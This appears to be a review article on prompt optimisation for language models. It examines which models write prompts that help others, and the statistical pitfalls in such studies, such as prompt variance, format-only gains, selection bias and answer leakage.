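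Suppose a writer's prompts for the same task typically differ by five points in how much they help. With one prompt per task, this variation alone adds an error of about one point to the writer's average over 23 tasks, and about 1.5 points to the difference between two writers' averages. Combining this with the 1.3 points of error from the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 2.0 for the difference. The gap between Gemini's prompts and GPT-4o's own would then be only about one standard error. Using five prompts per task would reduce the 1.5 points to about 0.7.

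A few prompts can also account for much of an average gain. With its own prompts, GPT-4o improved by 20 points on the sarcasm task, 12 on judging whether statements about sport are plausible and 8 on finding translation errors. Those three tasks make up about half of its average gain of 3.53 points, and the other 20 tasks improved by about two points on average. The three are not typical, because Chen and colleagues chose to highlight them partly for their strong gains. But a poor instruction for the sarcasm task alone could have lowered the average by nearly a point.

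Questions that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the usual standard error, which treats them as independent, can be too small. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. In a prompt study, each task is a group. When all the tasks have the same number of questions, the corrected standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the task gains divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the gains on 23 tasks had a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. This correction suits a claim about similar tasks in general, but for a claim about these 23 tasks only, it is better to write several prompts for each task.

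Galeone and colleagues ran their prompt optimiser, AloLab, five times for each recipient and found that some writers were much more consistent than others. AloLab shows the writer the recipient's right and wrong answers and has it revise the prompt three times. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama averaged 84.2% on GSM8K with the final prompts, and its scores varied by less than a point. When Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, was the writer, Llama averaged 61.0% with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. Two of Haiku's five runs produced prompts about as good as Sonnet's, while the other three led to scores below 50%. A researcher who ran each writer once would have had a 40% chance of finding almost no difference between them.

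Another safeguard is to measure a difference that should be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For prompts, a researcher could have one writer produce two sets under identical conditions, then compare them as if they came from different writers. If the two sets' scores differ by two points, a two-point gap between two different writers is little evidence that one writes better prompts.

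### Prompts that only repair the format

Even a gain far larger than chance may not be evidence of how well the prompt's writer understood the task. GPT-4o's results on GSM8K are an extreme example. Galeone and colleagues required each answer in JSON, and their main score counted only correct answers that a program could read. With the handwritten prompt, GPT-4o scored 0% because it wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, and the program reading the answers rejected every one. The optimised prompt told the model to leave out these markers, and the score rose to 95.2%.

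A more tolerant program, which could find the answer inside the wrapping, scored the handwritten prompt at 95.7%. The gain is therefore 95 points by the strict count and about zero by the tolerant one. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, showed the same pattern, rising from 0% to 87.4% by the strict count although 88.4% of its answers had already been correct.

The gain of 95 points is useful to a company whose software rejects badly formatted answers, but it should not count as evidence that the prompt improved GPT-4o's arithmetic. Scoring the answers from both prompts with both the strict and the tolerant program separates gains in formatting from gains in arithmetic, provided the tolerant program treats the two prompts alike.

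Sometimes a format rule interacts with the task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Llama 3.1 8B often wrote its answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation for formulas, whose backslashes produced invalid JSON. AloLab's writer addressed this by asking for plain text such as "3/4" instead. The share of readable answers rose from 47.4% to 77.9%, and the share of answers both readable and correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. The second share grew proportionally much more than the first, so better formatting alone may not explain the whole gain.

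### Worked examples and selection

Some optimisers add both an instruction and worked examples to a prompt. The recipient may then improve by copying the pattern of the examples, whatever the instruction says. In the chess study, two of the six optimisers only selected examples, so their gains did not come from a written instruction. To separate the effects, a researcher can test the recipient with the baseline, the examples alone, the written instruction alone, and both together. The instruction helps if adding it improves results while the examples stay the same.

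Selection can also inflate a gain, because if an optimiser tries 50 prompts and reports the highest score, some of that score is luck. Suppose all 50 are equally good, the optimiser tests them all on the same 100 questions, and any two get different results on 10 of those questions. The winner will appear about five points better than it really is, and this advantage will disappear on new questions.

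The remedy is to keep the final test questions out of the search. Galeone and colleagues divided GSM8K into 150 questions for revising prompts, 100 for choosing the best version and 1,319 for the final test. They compared each optimised prompt with the handwritten one using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions answered correctly with just one of the two prompts and tests whether one prompt wins more often than chance would explain. Across three small models and two datasets, 29 of 30 runs showed a significant improvement under the strict count. In the other run, the recipient stopped producing valid JSON partway through the search and never resumed.

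### Prompts that contain the answer

A model that only copies the answer from a prompt written for that question will seem to have benefited from good advice. Several studies that pass one model's reasoning to another show how large this effect can be. That reasoning contains much more of the solution than an instruction normally would, because it is an attempt to solve the question.

In *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, Khalafyan (2025) used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about 448 science questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test with four options per question. Each model then received the reasoning of all five, including its own, and had to reply with a single letter. This gave 25 pairings of a reasoning model with an answering model.

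Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the model that did the reasoning. The smallest model scored 14.1% with its own reasoning and 54.2% with reasoning from the largest. The largest model fell from 59.2% to 20.5% when it answered from the smallest model's reasoning. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because some of the reasoning did not lead to a usable answer letter. Replacing the smallest reasoning model with the largest added 38 points on average across the five answering models, while replacing the smallest answering model with the largest added only eight.

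| Model that reasoned | Its own accuracy | Average accuracy of the four other models with its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.2% | 55.8% |

Khalafyan concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the size of the model that answers. But the recipients got the full reasoning, which would often include the answer, and Khalafyan does not describe removing it. If the recipients had copied the answer each time, the last two columns of the table would be identical, and they are within about five points of each other. These results are therefore poor evidence that large models write better instructions. The larger models were also more accurate at every step, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of accuracy. Khalafyan gives the uncertainty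 of each score as about 0.06 points, but sampling 448 questions alone adds a standard error of up to about 2.4 points.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, examined when the answer appears. They took reasoning from three stronger models, divided each piece into ten parts and gave four weaker models progressively more of it. The weaker models had to answer at once in one version of the test and could continue reasoning first in the other. With the complete reasoning, they came within half a point of the stronger models on average on AIME (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro, and within four points on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

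On AIME, recipients that had to answer at once mostly copied the answer from the stronger model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues looked at cases where the stronger model was right and the recipient eventually was too. In 94.5% of them, the recipient first answered correctly only once the correct number had appeared in that reasoning. When recipients could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the number appeared.

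Some of those early successes must be on problems the recipient could have solved unaided, so Cheng and colleagues looked separately at 494 cases in which it failed without help but succeeded before the answer appeared in the text. In 235, the text mainly set up an approach, for instance by defining the right quantities or dividing the problem into cases. In 234, it already contained intermediate results, and the remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these categories, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. Advice on how to approach a problem can evidently help without giving away the answer, though this advice was specific to one question.

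The other two datasets show why a simple search for the answer is not always enough. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the answer had appeared, even when recipients had to reply at once, probably because they already knew some of the material. On ZebraLogic, a prompt can give away most of an answer without stating it in full, because each answer consists of many separate facts, such as who lives in which house. Recipients that had to reply at once first got the whole puzzle right after seeing an average of 82.8% of these facts, while those that could continue reasoning needed only 37.7%.

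Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, removed explicit answers before passing reasoning among five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 100 medical calculations, they compared each recipient's answers with those it gave when it had no reasoning to read. They counted the wrong answers that the reasoning corrected and the correct answers that it made wrong, and found some of each. None of their methods of producing the reasoning raised accuracy for every pair of models. Deleting the final answer doesn't fully prevent the reasoning from revealing it, because the recipient may need to do only one more addition.

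For a per-question prompt, a stronger check is to swap prompts between questions of the same task. If a prompt written for one question helps just as much with another, it must contain general advice about the task. If the gain disappears, the prompt depended on something specific to its question, which may have been the answer. Another check is to compare the recipient's accuracy with the writer's. If a weak recipient matches a strong writer once given the prompt, and makes the same mistakes, it is probably copying.

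## Which models write useful prompts

Stronger models usually write better prompts than weaker ones, but the advantage varies widely. In the studies below, switching to a stronger prompt writer changed the average score of the model receiving the prompts by between −7 and +23 points. The advantage tends to be largest when the writer has to work out why the recipient is failing. Often, stronger models do better because they write fewer bad prompts, and their best prompts are not much better than those of weaker models.

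### Early comparisons

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced APE in 2022, compared how well eight OpenAI models wrote prompts. Four were plain language models of increasing size, and OpenAI had trained the other four, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. Each model wrote 250 instructions for a task, and the researchers scored each one on 50 questions. Larger models generally wrote better instructions, as did the InstructGPT models. When the task was to form plurals, every instruction from the largest InstructGPT model worked reasonably well, but on a harder task, half of its instructions were off topic. Finding a good prompt also cost less with larger models, despite their higher price per word, probably because they needed fewer attempts.

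OPRO, an optimiser from Google DeepMind, gives a model its earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it for a better one. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) later tested whether small models could improve their own prompts this way. They ran OPRO with five models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Each model wrote instructions for itself, and the baseline was the phrase "Let's think step by step".

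| Model | Baseline | OPRO's instruction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.26% | 29.81% | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52% | 32.13% | −5.39 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.75% | 31.24% | −1.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.35% | 27.98% | −11.37 |
| Gemini Pro | 71.29% | 76.92% | 5.63 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller models, among which they count Llama 2 70B, cannot optimise their own prompts. Their table is weak evidence for that. The searches with Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B ended on the same instruction, "The correlation is present", which raised the 7B model's score and lowered the 70B model's. The difference in gain therefore came entirely from how the two models responded to the instruction.

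The wording of the request to the writer also affected the final scores. With Llama 2 13B, four versions of the request led to scores between 10.4% and 31.2%, a wider range than most of the differences between models in the table.

Larger recipients also tend to gain less from optimisation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one optimiser on models of several sizes. On SST-5, a benchmark for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the relative improvement in accuracy was 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 5.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 1.1% (from 56.0% to 56.6%) for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A study in which every model writes its own prompts therefore mixes two effects, because a larger model may write better prompts but gain less from them. To separate the effects, researchers have to give prompts from different writers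 to the same recipient.

### Writing without seeing the recipient's mistakes

Chen and colleagues had language models of different sizes write prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, giving them only three questions per task, without answers. Prompts from Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 helped recipients from several model families. Prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B were generally less effective and sometimes lowered the recipient's score.

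A weak model may write better prompts if the procedure breaks the work into steps. Chen and colleagues class five of their models as small: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. All five scored lower with instructions they wrote directly from the sample questions than with the plain task label, by 1.6 points on average. When they first drafted a plan for each question, as Strategy-Induct requires, four of the five improved on the label, and the average gain was 2.5 points.

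The same change helped large models less. For Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp and GPT-4o, the average gain was 2.1 points without plans and 3.5 with them. Planning added about four points for the small models and one and a half for the large ones. But each model followed instructions it had written itself, so some of the difference may reflect how well the models followed instructions rather than how well they wrote them.

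*Spurious Prompts* compares Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters as prompt writers. The search tests a batch of prompts, keeps the five best and has the writer produce variations on them. The writer is therefore shown which prompts worked, but not the recipient's wrong answers. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The scores are averages over three recipients: Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. The averages leave out a fourth recipient, Qwen3.5-27B, because it was also the largest writer.

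| Writer | MATH500 | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.0% | 43.2% |

Average scores rose with each larger writer on the mathematics problems but barely changed on the medical questions. Individual recipients did not always follow the average. OLMo 3 7B scored 36.3% on MATH500 with the smallest writer's prompts and 33.0% with the middle writer's. On GSM8K, it scored 75.0% with the smallest writer's prompts and 89.7% with the largest writer's.

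*Spurious Prompts* attributes the advantage of larger prompt-writing models to a more effective search among prompts that never mention the task. This advantage may carry over to ordinary prompt optimisation, where the model also has to come up with varied candidates.

### Writing with the recipient's mistakes in view

Prompt optimisers that return failed answers to the writer give it a harder task, and how much a stronger writer helps depends on the optimiser. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested two pairs of writers, each with a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, and always used GPT-4.1 as the recipient. The table shows the average final score across HotpotQA, LiveBench-Math and Formula.

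| Optimiser | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective Prompt Tuning | 68.5 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| ACE | 71.6 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| GEPA | 61.3 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| MIPRO | 62.3 | 63.6 | 60.0 | 61.3 |

The optimisers started from different prompts, but each one used the same starting prompt for all four writers, so comparisons along a row are fair. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the writer added 5.8 points under Reflective Prompt Tuning. Under the other three optimisers, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.3. The pattern was similar but weaker for the Gemini pair, which gained 2.4 points under Reflective Prompt Tuning and between 1.0 and 1.7 under the others.

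Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say this is because their method relies on the writer model to identify which recurring failures the prompt caused and to judge whether its earlier edits worked. The other optimisers limit the harm from a poor writer model, either by testing its proposals before accepting them or, in ACE's case, by leaving the main prompt unchanged.

More than half of the 5.8-point difference, however, comes from one task. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, Reflective Prompt Tuning reached 84.0% with GPT-5 but only 73.5% to 74.0% with the other three writers, barely above its starting score of 72.3%. ACE reached at least 83.0% on Formula with every writer, including the two weaker ones. The weaker models could evidently write down what GPT-4.1 needed for these calculations when they drew lessons from one question at a time, but they apparently could not extract it from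 a report on the whole training set. The advantage of a stronger writer is more consistent on LiveBench-Math, where GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 4.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Flash-Lite by 5.5.

### When a stronger writer makes no difference

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) found no benefit from a stronger writer on three tasks they designed. The recipient's tasks were to label strings such as colour codes and internet addresses with exact category names, sort support requests into six queues, and answer customers according to a company's policies. The starting prompts left out the category names, queues and policies, so the writer had to work them out from the recipient's failures.

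The writer was either GPT-4.1 mini or the stronger GPT-4.1, and the recipient was always GPT-4.1 mini. In some versions of the experiment, the writer started each round from the original prompt, and in others it started from the best prompt so far. The scores are averages over the three tasks, with ten runs per task.

| Prompt the writer revises | Feedback | GPT-4.1 mini writes | GPT-4.1 writes |
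|---|---|---|---|
| The original | None | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| The original | Four failures | 40.1% | 39.4% |
| The original | Summary of all failures | 70.1% | 63.1% |
| The best so far | Four failures | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| The best so far | Summary of all failures | 89.0% | 86.5% |

GPT-4.1 did not write meaningfully better prompts than GPT-4.1 mini, and it did somewhat worse when given summaries of all the failures. Keeping earlier edits mattered far more than which of the two models wrote the prompt. When GPT-4.1 revised the best prompt so far, scores averaged 38 points higher than when it revised the original.

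The tasks help explain the result, because even a very capable writer cannot infer a particular company's terms for giving a customer a $10 credit. It has to find them in the feedback and copy them into the prompt, which both models could do. When the writer went back to the original prompt each round, it lost what it had found in earlier rounds. The last two rows also left little room for a better writer to improve the score.

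Clearer instructions to the writer can improve results more than this change of model did. Yang and Shi tested GPT-4.1 mini on 12 categories of bank customers' questions, again with the category names missing from the starting prompt. When they added one sentence to the writer's instructions, telling it to copy every fact about the task from the feedback into the prompt, the recipient's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 85.6%. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2% on a translation task whose starting prompt already listed all the options.

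These experiments cover a narrow range of ability and use small test sets of 12 to 36 questions. They are a good guide to jobs where the prompt mainly has to contain information, such as a company's product codes or returns policy, but a poor guide when the writer has to devise a method.

### Newer writers

In *APO-DD* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to separate overlapping conversations in a group chat. When the stronger Qwen3.8-Flash wrote the task instruction instead of Qwen3.5-9B itself, the average score rose from 54.4 to 56.6. That average covers four methods of assigning messages to conversations. The score rose by 4.3, 8.4 and 0.9 points with the first three but fell by 4.6 with the fourth, so a test of the fourth alone would have suggested that the stronger model was the worse writer.

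In some recent studies, the writer revises a whole harness, the code and instructions that control how a model uses tools and divides up its work. *MoMHa* (2026) kept Claude Haiku 4.5 as the recipient and scored harnesses on a combination of accuracy, safety and the amount of text the model processed. On three types of task, harnesses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.413. Those written by Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, two models with downloadable weights, both averaged at least 0.454, even though Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and is much weaker at programming than Sonnet 4.6. Three types of task are too few to rank the writers, but the result suggests that the strongest available model doesn't always write the best harness.

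*Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) tested five writers from 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The recipient, Qwen3.5-Plus, had to repair faults in real software. A new search method beat the standard one with all five writers, though by varying amounts, which suggests that the method does not depend on one particular writer. Because a harness includes code, neither study can isolate how well these models write instructions.

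### Weak writers are less predictable

The average score for a weak prompt writer can be misleading. Galeone and colleagues tested prompts written by Claude models on Llama 3.1 8B, using GSM8K. Llama averaged 84.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompts and 61.0% with Claude 3 Haiku's, but none of Haiku's five runs scored close to 61.0%. Two were about as good as Sonnet's best. If those two scored around 84%, the other three must have averaged about 46%, hardly better than the 44.4% scored by the handwritten prompt that every run started with.

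Much of the writer's job in this experiment was to get the answers into valid JSON, since Llama got 76.9% of the problems right without any instructions when the format did not matter. Sonnet also received a short description of the recipient, including its size and model family, but removing it lowered the average score across three recipients by only 0.7 points. Since general knowledge about small models contributed so little, Sonnet probably outperforms Haiku because it is better at interpreting failed answers and acting on them.

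If a weak writer succeeds only some of the time, repeating the search can make up for much of its weakness. Suppose each run with Haiku has a 40% chance of success, as the five runs suggest. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is then

1 − 0.6ᵏ

which is 78% for three runs and 92% for five. The successful run would be easy to pick out, because a difference of almost 40 points is obvious even on 100 validation questions. The 40% is a rough estimate, though, and the true rate could be much lower or higher. On this evidence, a stronger writer mainly saves the user from having to run the search several times and test the results.

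Galeone and colleagues chose Llama for this comparison because Sonnet's results had varied least with it, so the contrast between the writers may be sharper than it would be with another recipient. Sonnet was much less reliable when it wrote for Qwen 2.5 7B. On MATH, the harder set of problems, two of its five runs scored near zero because Qwen wrote formulas in a form the marking program did not recognise. A strong writer's results can therefore also be unpredictable if the recipient has a habit that is hard to correct.

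Choosing the best of many prompts also narrowed the gap between two writers in *P^2O* (2026), which alternates between training a model and searching for prompts that help it with difficult problems. The recipient was Qwen3-4B, and the writer was either Qwen3-4B itself or the much stronger Kimi K2. On hard mathematics problems, the recipient averaged 24.4% over all of Kimi K2's prompts and 16.2% over its own, a difference of 8.2 points. With the best prompt from each writer, it scored 31.7% and 26.7%, a difference of 5.0 points. (The search had used the same problems to choose prompts, so all four scores are probably somewhat too high.)

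The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to give the same answers without the prompts. After full training, the version that had used Kimi K2's prompts averaged 57.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the version that had written its own. They think Kimi K2's prompts drew out reasoning too far from what the small model could do unaided, so it retained less of the improvement.

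## Whether task accuracy predicts prompt quality better than parameter count

Someone who needs prompts for a small model has to choose a model to write them before seeing any of its prompts. Size and task accuracy are the two obvious guides, and Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is better. They are probably right, but their own evidence is thin. The best support comes from a study in which models tutored other models one question at a time, so a tutor could help simply by knowing the answer.

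### The published claim

Chen and colleagues argue that task accuracy predicts prompt quality better than parameter count, based mainly on two Google models. Using instructions each model wrote for itself, Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp scored 86.72% on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.45%. The two models wrote prompts of comparable quality, although Pro Exp is larger. If size were the better predictor, Pro Exp's prompts should have been clearly better.

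One pair of models cannot establish a general rule. Google has not published the parameter count of either model in this pair, and Chen and colleagues call Pro Exp larger without giving a figure, so a reader cannot tell whether it is slightly larger or ten times as large.

The two accuracy scores are supposed to predict prompt quality, but they also partly depend on it, because each model was following an instruction it had written itself. With only the short task labels, Pro Exp scored 83.62% and Flash 78.33%, a gap of 5.3 points instead of 1.3. By that measure, the models differ considerably in accuracy but still write similar prompts, which counts against the claim.

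The prompt used to measure accuracy can change which of two models looks more accurate. GPT-4o mini scored 79.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 78.3% with the task labels, but Flash led by 85.5% to 82.3% when each model followed its own instructions. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that optimising the prompts significantly changed the rankings of the models it tested, although the study used only two optimisers and did not repeat the runs.

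Estimating undisclosed model sizes is also risky. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on literary and linguistic analysis and found a linear correlation of 0.56 between parameter count and average mark, using estimated sizes for three proprietary models. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, the relationship was not statistically significant.

### Eight models of known size

Meta and Mistral have published the sizes of eight models that Chen and colleagues tested. The table shows each model's accuracy on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks with the task labels, and the gain from using instructions it wrote itself.

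| Model | Parameters | Baseline accuracy | Gain, own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 62.03% | 3.30 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 12 billion | 56.46% | −0.75 |
| Mistral Small 2 | 22 billion | 70.14% | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 billion | 75.07% | 5.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 82.09% | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 83.59% | 3.71 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 82.03% | 3.94 |
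| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 85.04% | 3.48 |

The gain has a correlation of 0.67 with baseline accuracy and 0.40 with the logarithm of size, which counts each doubling equally. Accuracy is therefore the better predictor in this sample. With only eight models, however, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.93 for accuracy and from −0.42 to 0.86 for size. Because both correlations come from the same models, the fairest comparison tests the difference between them directly, and a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in eight. Removing Mistral Nemo 12B alone lowers the correlations to 0.41 and 0.20.

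The same calculation on Chen and colleagues' other two datasets gives different answers.

| Dataset | Correlation of gain with baseline accuracy | Correlation of gain with log size |
|---|---|---|
| BBH-Induct | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Evals-Induct | −0.69 | −0.63 |
| Shift Cipher | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On Evals-Induct, the larger and more accurate models gained less from their own instructions. Mistral Large 2 had the highest baseline of the eight models and lost 3.7 points, while the two weakest models each gained about 3.5. On the cipher, accuracy and size predict the gain about equally well. Accuracy's advantage over size as a predictor on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks may therefore be specific to that dataset.

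The correlation also depends on how accuracy is measured. A model that does well by chance in the baseline test looks more accurate but also shows a smaller gain, which lowers the correlation. Using accuracy with the model's own instructions has the opposite effect, raising the correlation on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks from 0.67 to 0.77. Measuring accuracy on different questions is cleaner. Baseline accuracy on Evals-Induct has a correlation of 0.57 with the gains on BIG-Bench Hard, which is still higher than the correlation for size.

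A model's gain from its own prompts also depends on both how well it writes instructions and how well it follows them. For the three Llama 3.1 models, comparing each model's results with its own prompts against its results with GPT-4o's prompts removes most of this effect. Llama 3.1 70B's prompts were 1.6 points better than GPT-4o's, Llama 3.1 405B's were 0.5 points worse and Llama 3.1 8B's were 4.6 points worse. The smallest and least accurate model did worst, but the 70B model did better than the 405B model, the opposite of what either size or accuracy would predict.

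### Why accuracy could be the better guide

To explain how to do a task, a writer generally needs to know a method that works. A model that cannot decode a letter-shift cipher is unlikely to write a prompt that mentions wrapping around the end of the alphabet. Accuracy on the task is a fairly direct sign that the model has a working method.

Parameter count is a less direct sign of prompt quality than task accuracy, because it leaves out training data and technique. Mistral Small 2 and Mistral Small 3 have almost the same number of parameters, but the newer model was five points more accurate on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks and gained five points more from its own instructions. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues compared OpenAI models as prompt writers and found that both training to follow instructions and larger size improved the prompts.

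The more closely accuracy follows parameter count, the less it can add as a predictor of prompt quality. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) found that larger models within a family were consistently more accurate, but that parameter count predicted accuracy poorly across families. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, size accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy among nine models. When the researchers predicted each model's accuracy from the other eight, the figure fell to 43%. Comparing prompt-writing models from different families is therefore a better way to separate the effects of accuracy and size than comparing models from one family.

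Even if accuracy predicts prompt quality better than size does, size may still matter, because making a model larger usually makes it more accurate, which may improve its prompts. But once a buyer knows a model's accuracy, also knowing its size may do little to help predict how good its prompts will be.

### Evidence from models that tutor other models

Researchers have tested many more models as tutors than as prompt writers. Like a prompt writer, a tutor writes text meant to help another model answer correctly, but it usually does this in a conversation about a particular question rather than in one reusable instruction.

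The largest of these studies, *Teach2Eval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), had 26 models tutor four small ones with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 15,000 questions from 60 datasets. The small model answered a question, the tutor judged the answer and gave advice, and the small model tried again, for three rounds. The tutor did not receive the correct answer.

Excluding GPT-4o, whose size is unknown, and DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, leaves 24 tutors. A tutor's own accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with its students' average gain, compared with 0.65 for the logarithm of its size. If the models were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but many belong to the same families. Accuracy still has a correlation of about 0.7 with the gain among tutors of similar size, while the correlation between size and gain is below 0.1 among tutors of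 similar accuracy.

Some of the tutors form natural comparisons.

| Tutor | Parameters | Tutor's accuracy | Students' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 73.0% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 75.1% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 77.7% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 75.0% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 76.4% | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 79.2% | 6.9 |

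The three Llama models are the same size, and each newer version was both more accurate and a better tutor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B matched Llama 3.1 70B in accuracy with a fifth of the parameters, and its students gained slightly more. Both comparisons suggest that accuracy predicts tutoring quality better than size does. But Qwen2.5-32B was the most accurate of the 26 models and only the eleventh-best tutor. Of the two 14-billion-parameter models, the less accurate one's students gained almost three points more. That model had extra training on worked reasoning, which evidently improved its tutoring in a way its accuracy did not reflect.

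These results overstate how much accuracy matters for prompt writing, because the tutor saw each question and could work out the answer. In one example, a small model calculates a total of 298 cookies but chooses the option for 318. The tutor tells it that 298 is correct and that it should choose the matching option. A tutor that can solve the problem can give this help, but it could not put one question's answer into an instruction meant for every question in a task.

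### Where accuracy stops predicting

Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. Fourteen models tutored Llama 3.1 70B on 1,498 difficult questions, and neither the tutor's size nor its general ability reliably predicted the gain. The best tutor was Llama 3.1 70B itself, with a gain of 11.0 points. The gain was 6.1 points with Llama 3.1 405B, 4.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

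Llama 3.1 70B was both the student and the best tutor, and tutoring itself could have given it an advantage. However, it was also the best of three tutors when Qwen 2.5 72B or Mistral Nemo was the student. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that another developer trained further, produced a gain of only 4.1 points, so tutors of the same size and origin can differ greatly.

Some of the surprising results in the ranking are less certain than others. Llama 3.1 8B leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only about one standard error. Llama 3.1 70B leads the 405B version by 4.9 points, or nearly four standard errors, on the main set of questions, but by only 1.1 to 1.3 points on a set of 448 science questions, 198 of which were also in the main set.

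Much of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from what the tutor was told. In *Teach2Eval*, the tutor had to judge for itself whether the student was right, which a more accurate tutor can do better. Shi and colleagues told the tutor whether the student's first answer was right and limited each of the tutor's messages to about 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Under those conditions, asking useful questions may matter more than being able to solve the problem. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the 70B tutor asks why the student chose a particular step, while the 405B tutor has it calculate again.

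In a third experiment, tutors never saw the test questions, so they could not give away the answers. For *TeachBench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each tutor a list of topics from the syllabus for China's university entrance exam. The student was always Qwen2.5-7B, and the main test had 166 mathematics questions. The student gained 6.0 points when another copy of Qwen2.5-7B was the tutor, 7.1 with either GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, and 7.6 with the best tutor, Qwen3-235B. It gained 4.4 points from reading the list of topics alone, without a tutor.

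Tutors ranging from a small open model to GPT-5 differed by at most 1.6 points. In physics, Li and colleagues tried three strong tutors, and the student did worse after lessons from each, losing between 3.1 and 5.7 points. When tutors cannot help with the particular question, there may be little difference between them for accuracy or size to predict. Writing a task-level prompt is closer to this situation than to tutoring on a visible question, though the prompt writer sees a few sample questions.

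In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reusable instructions directly. Four Qwen3 models each wrote strategies for BIG-Bench tasks after seeing three solved examples, and three Qwen3 models followed the strategies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Writer | 1.7B recipient | 4B recipient | 8B recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.50 | 18.48 | 15.86 |
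| Qwen3-4B | 13.27 | 19.41 | 14.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.57 | 20.86 | 17.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.21 | 20.83 | 16.74 |

The largest writer was not the best for any recipient, though it trailed the 8B writer by only 0.03 points in one case. Averaged over the recipients, the best and worst writers were less than two points apart. The wording of the request to the writer mattered more. When the 8B writer wrote for the 4B recipient, 20.9% of answers were correct with a structured request and 17.0% with a free-form one.

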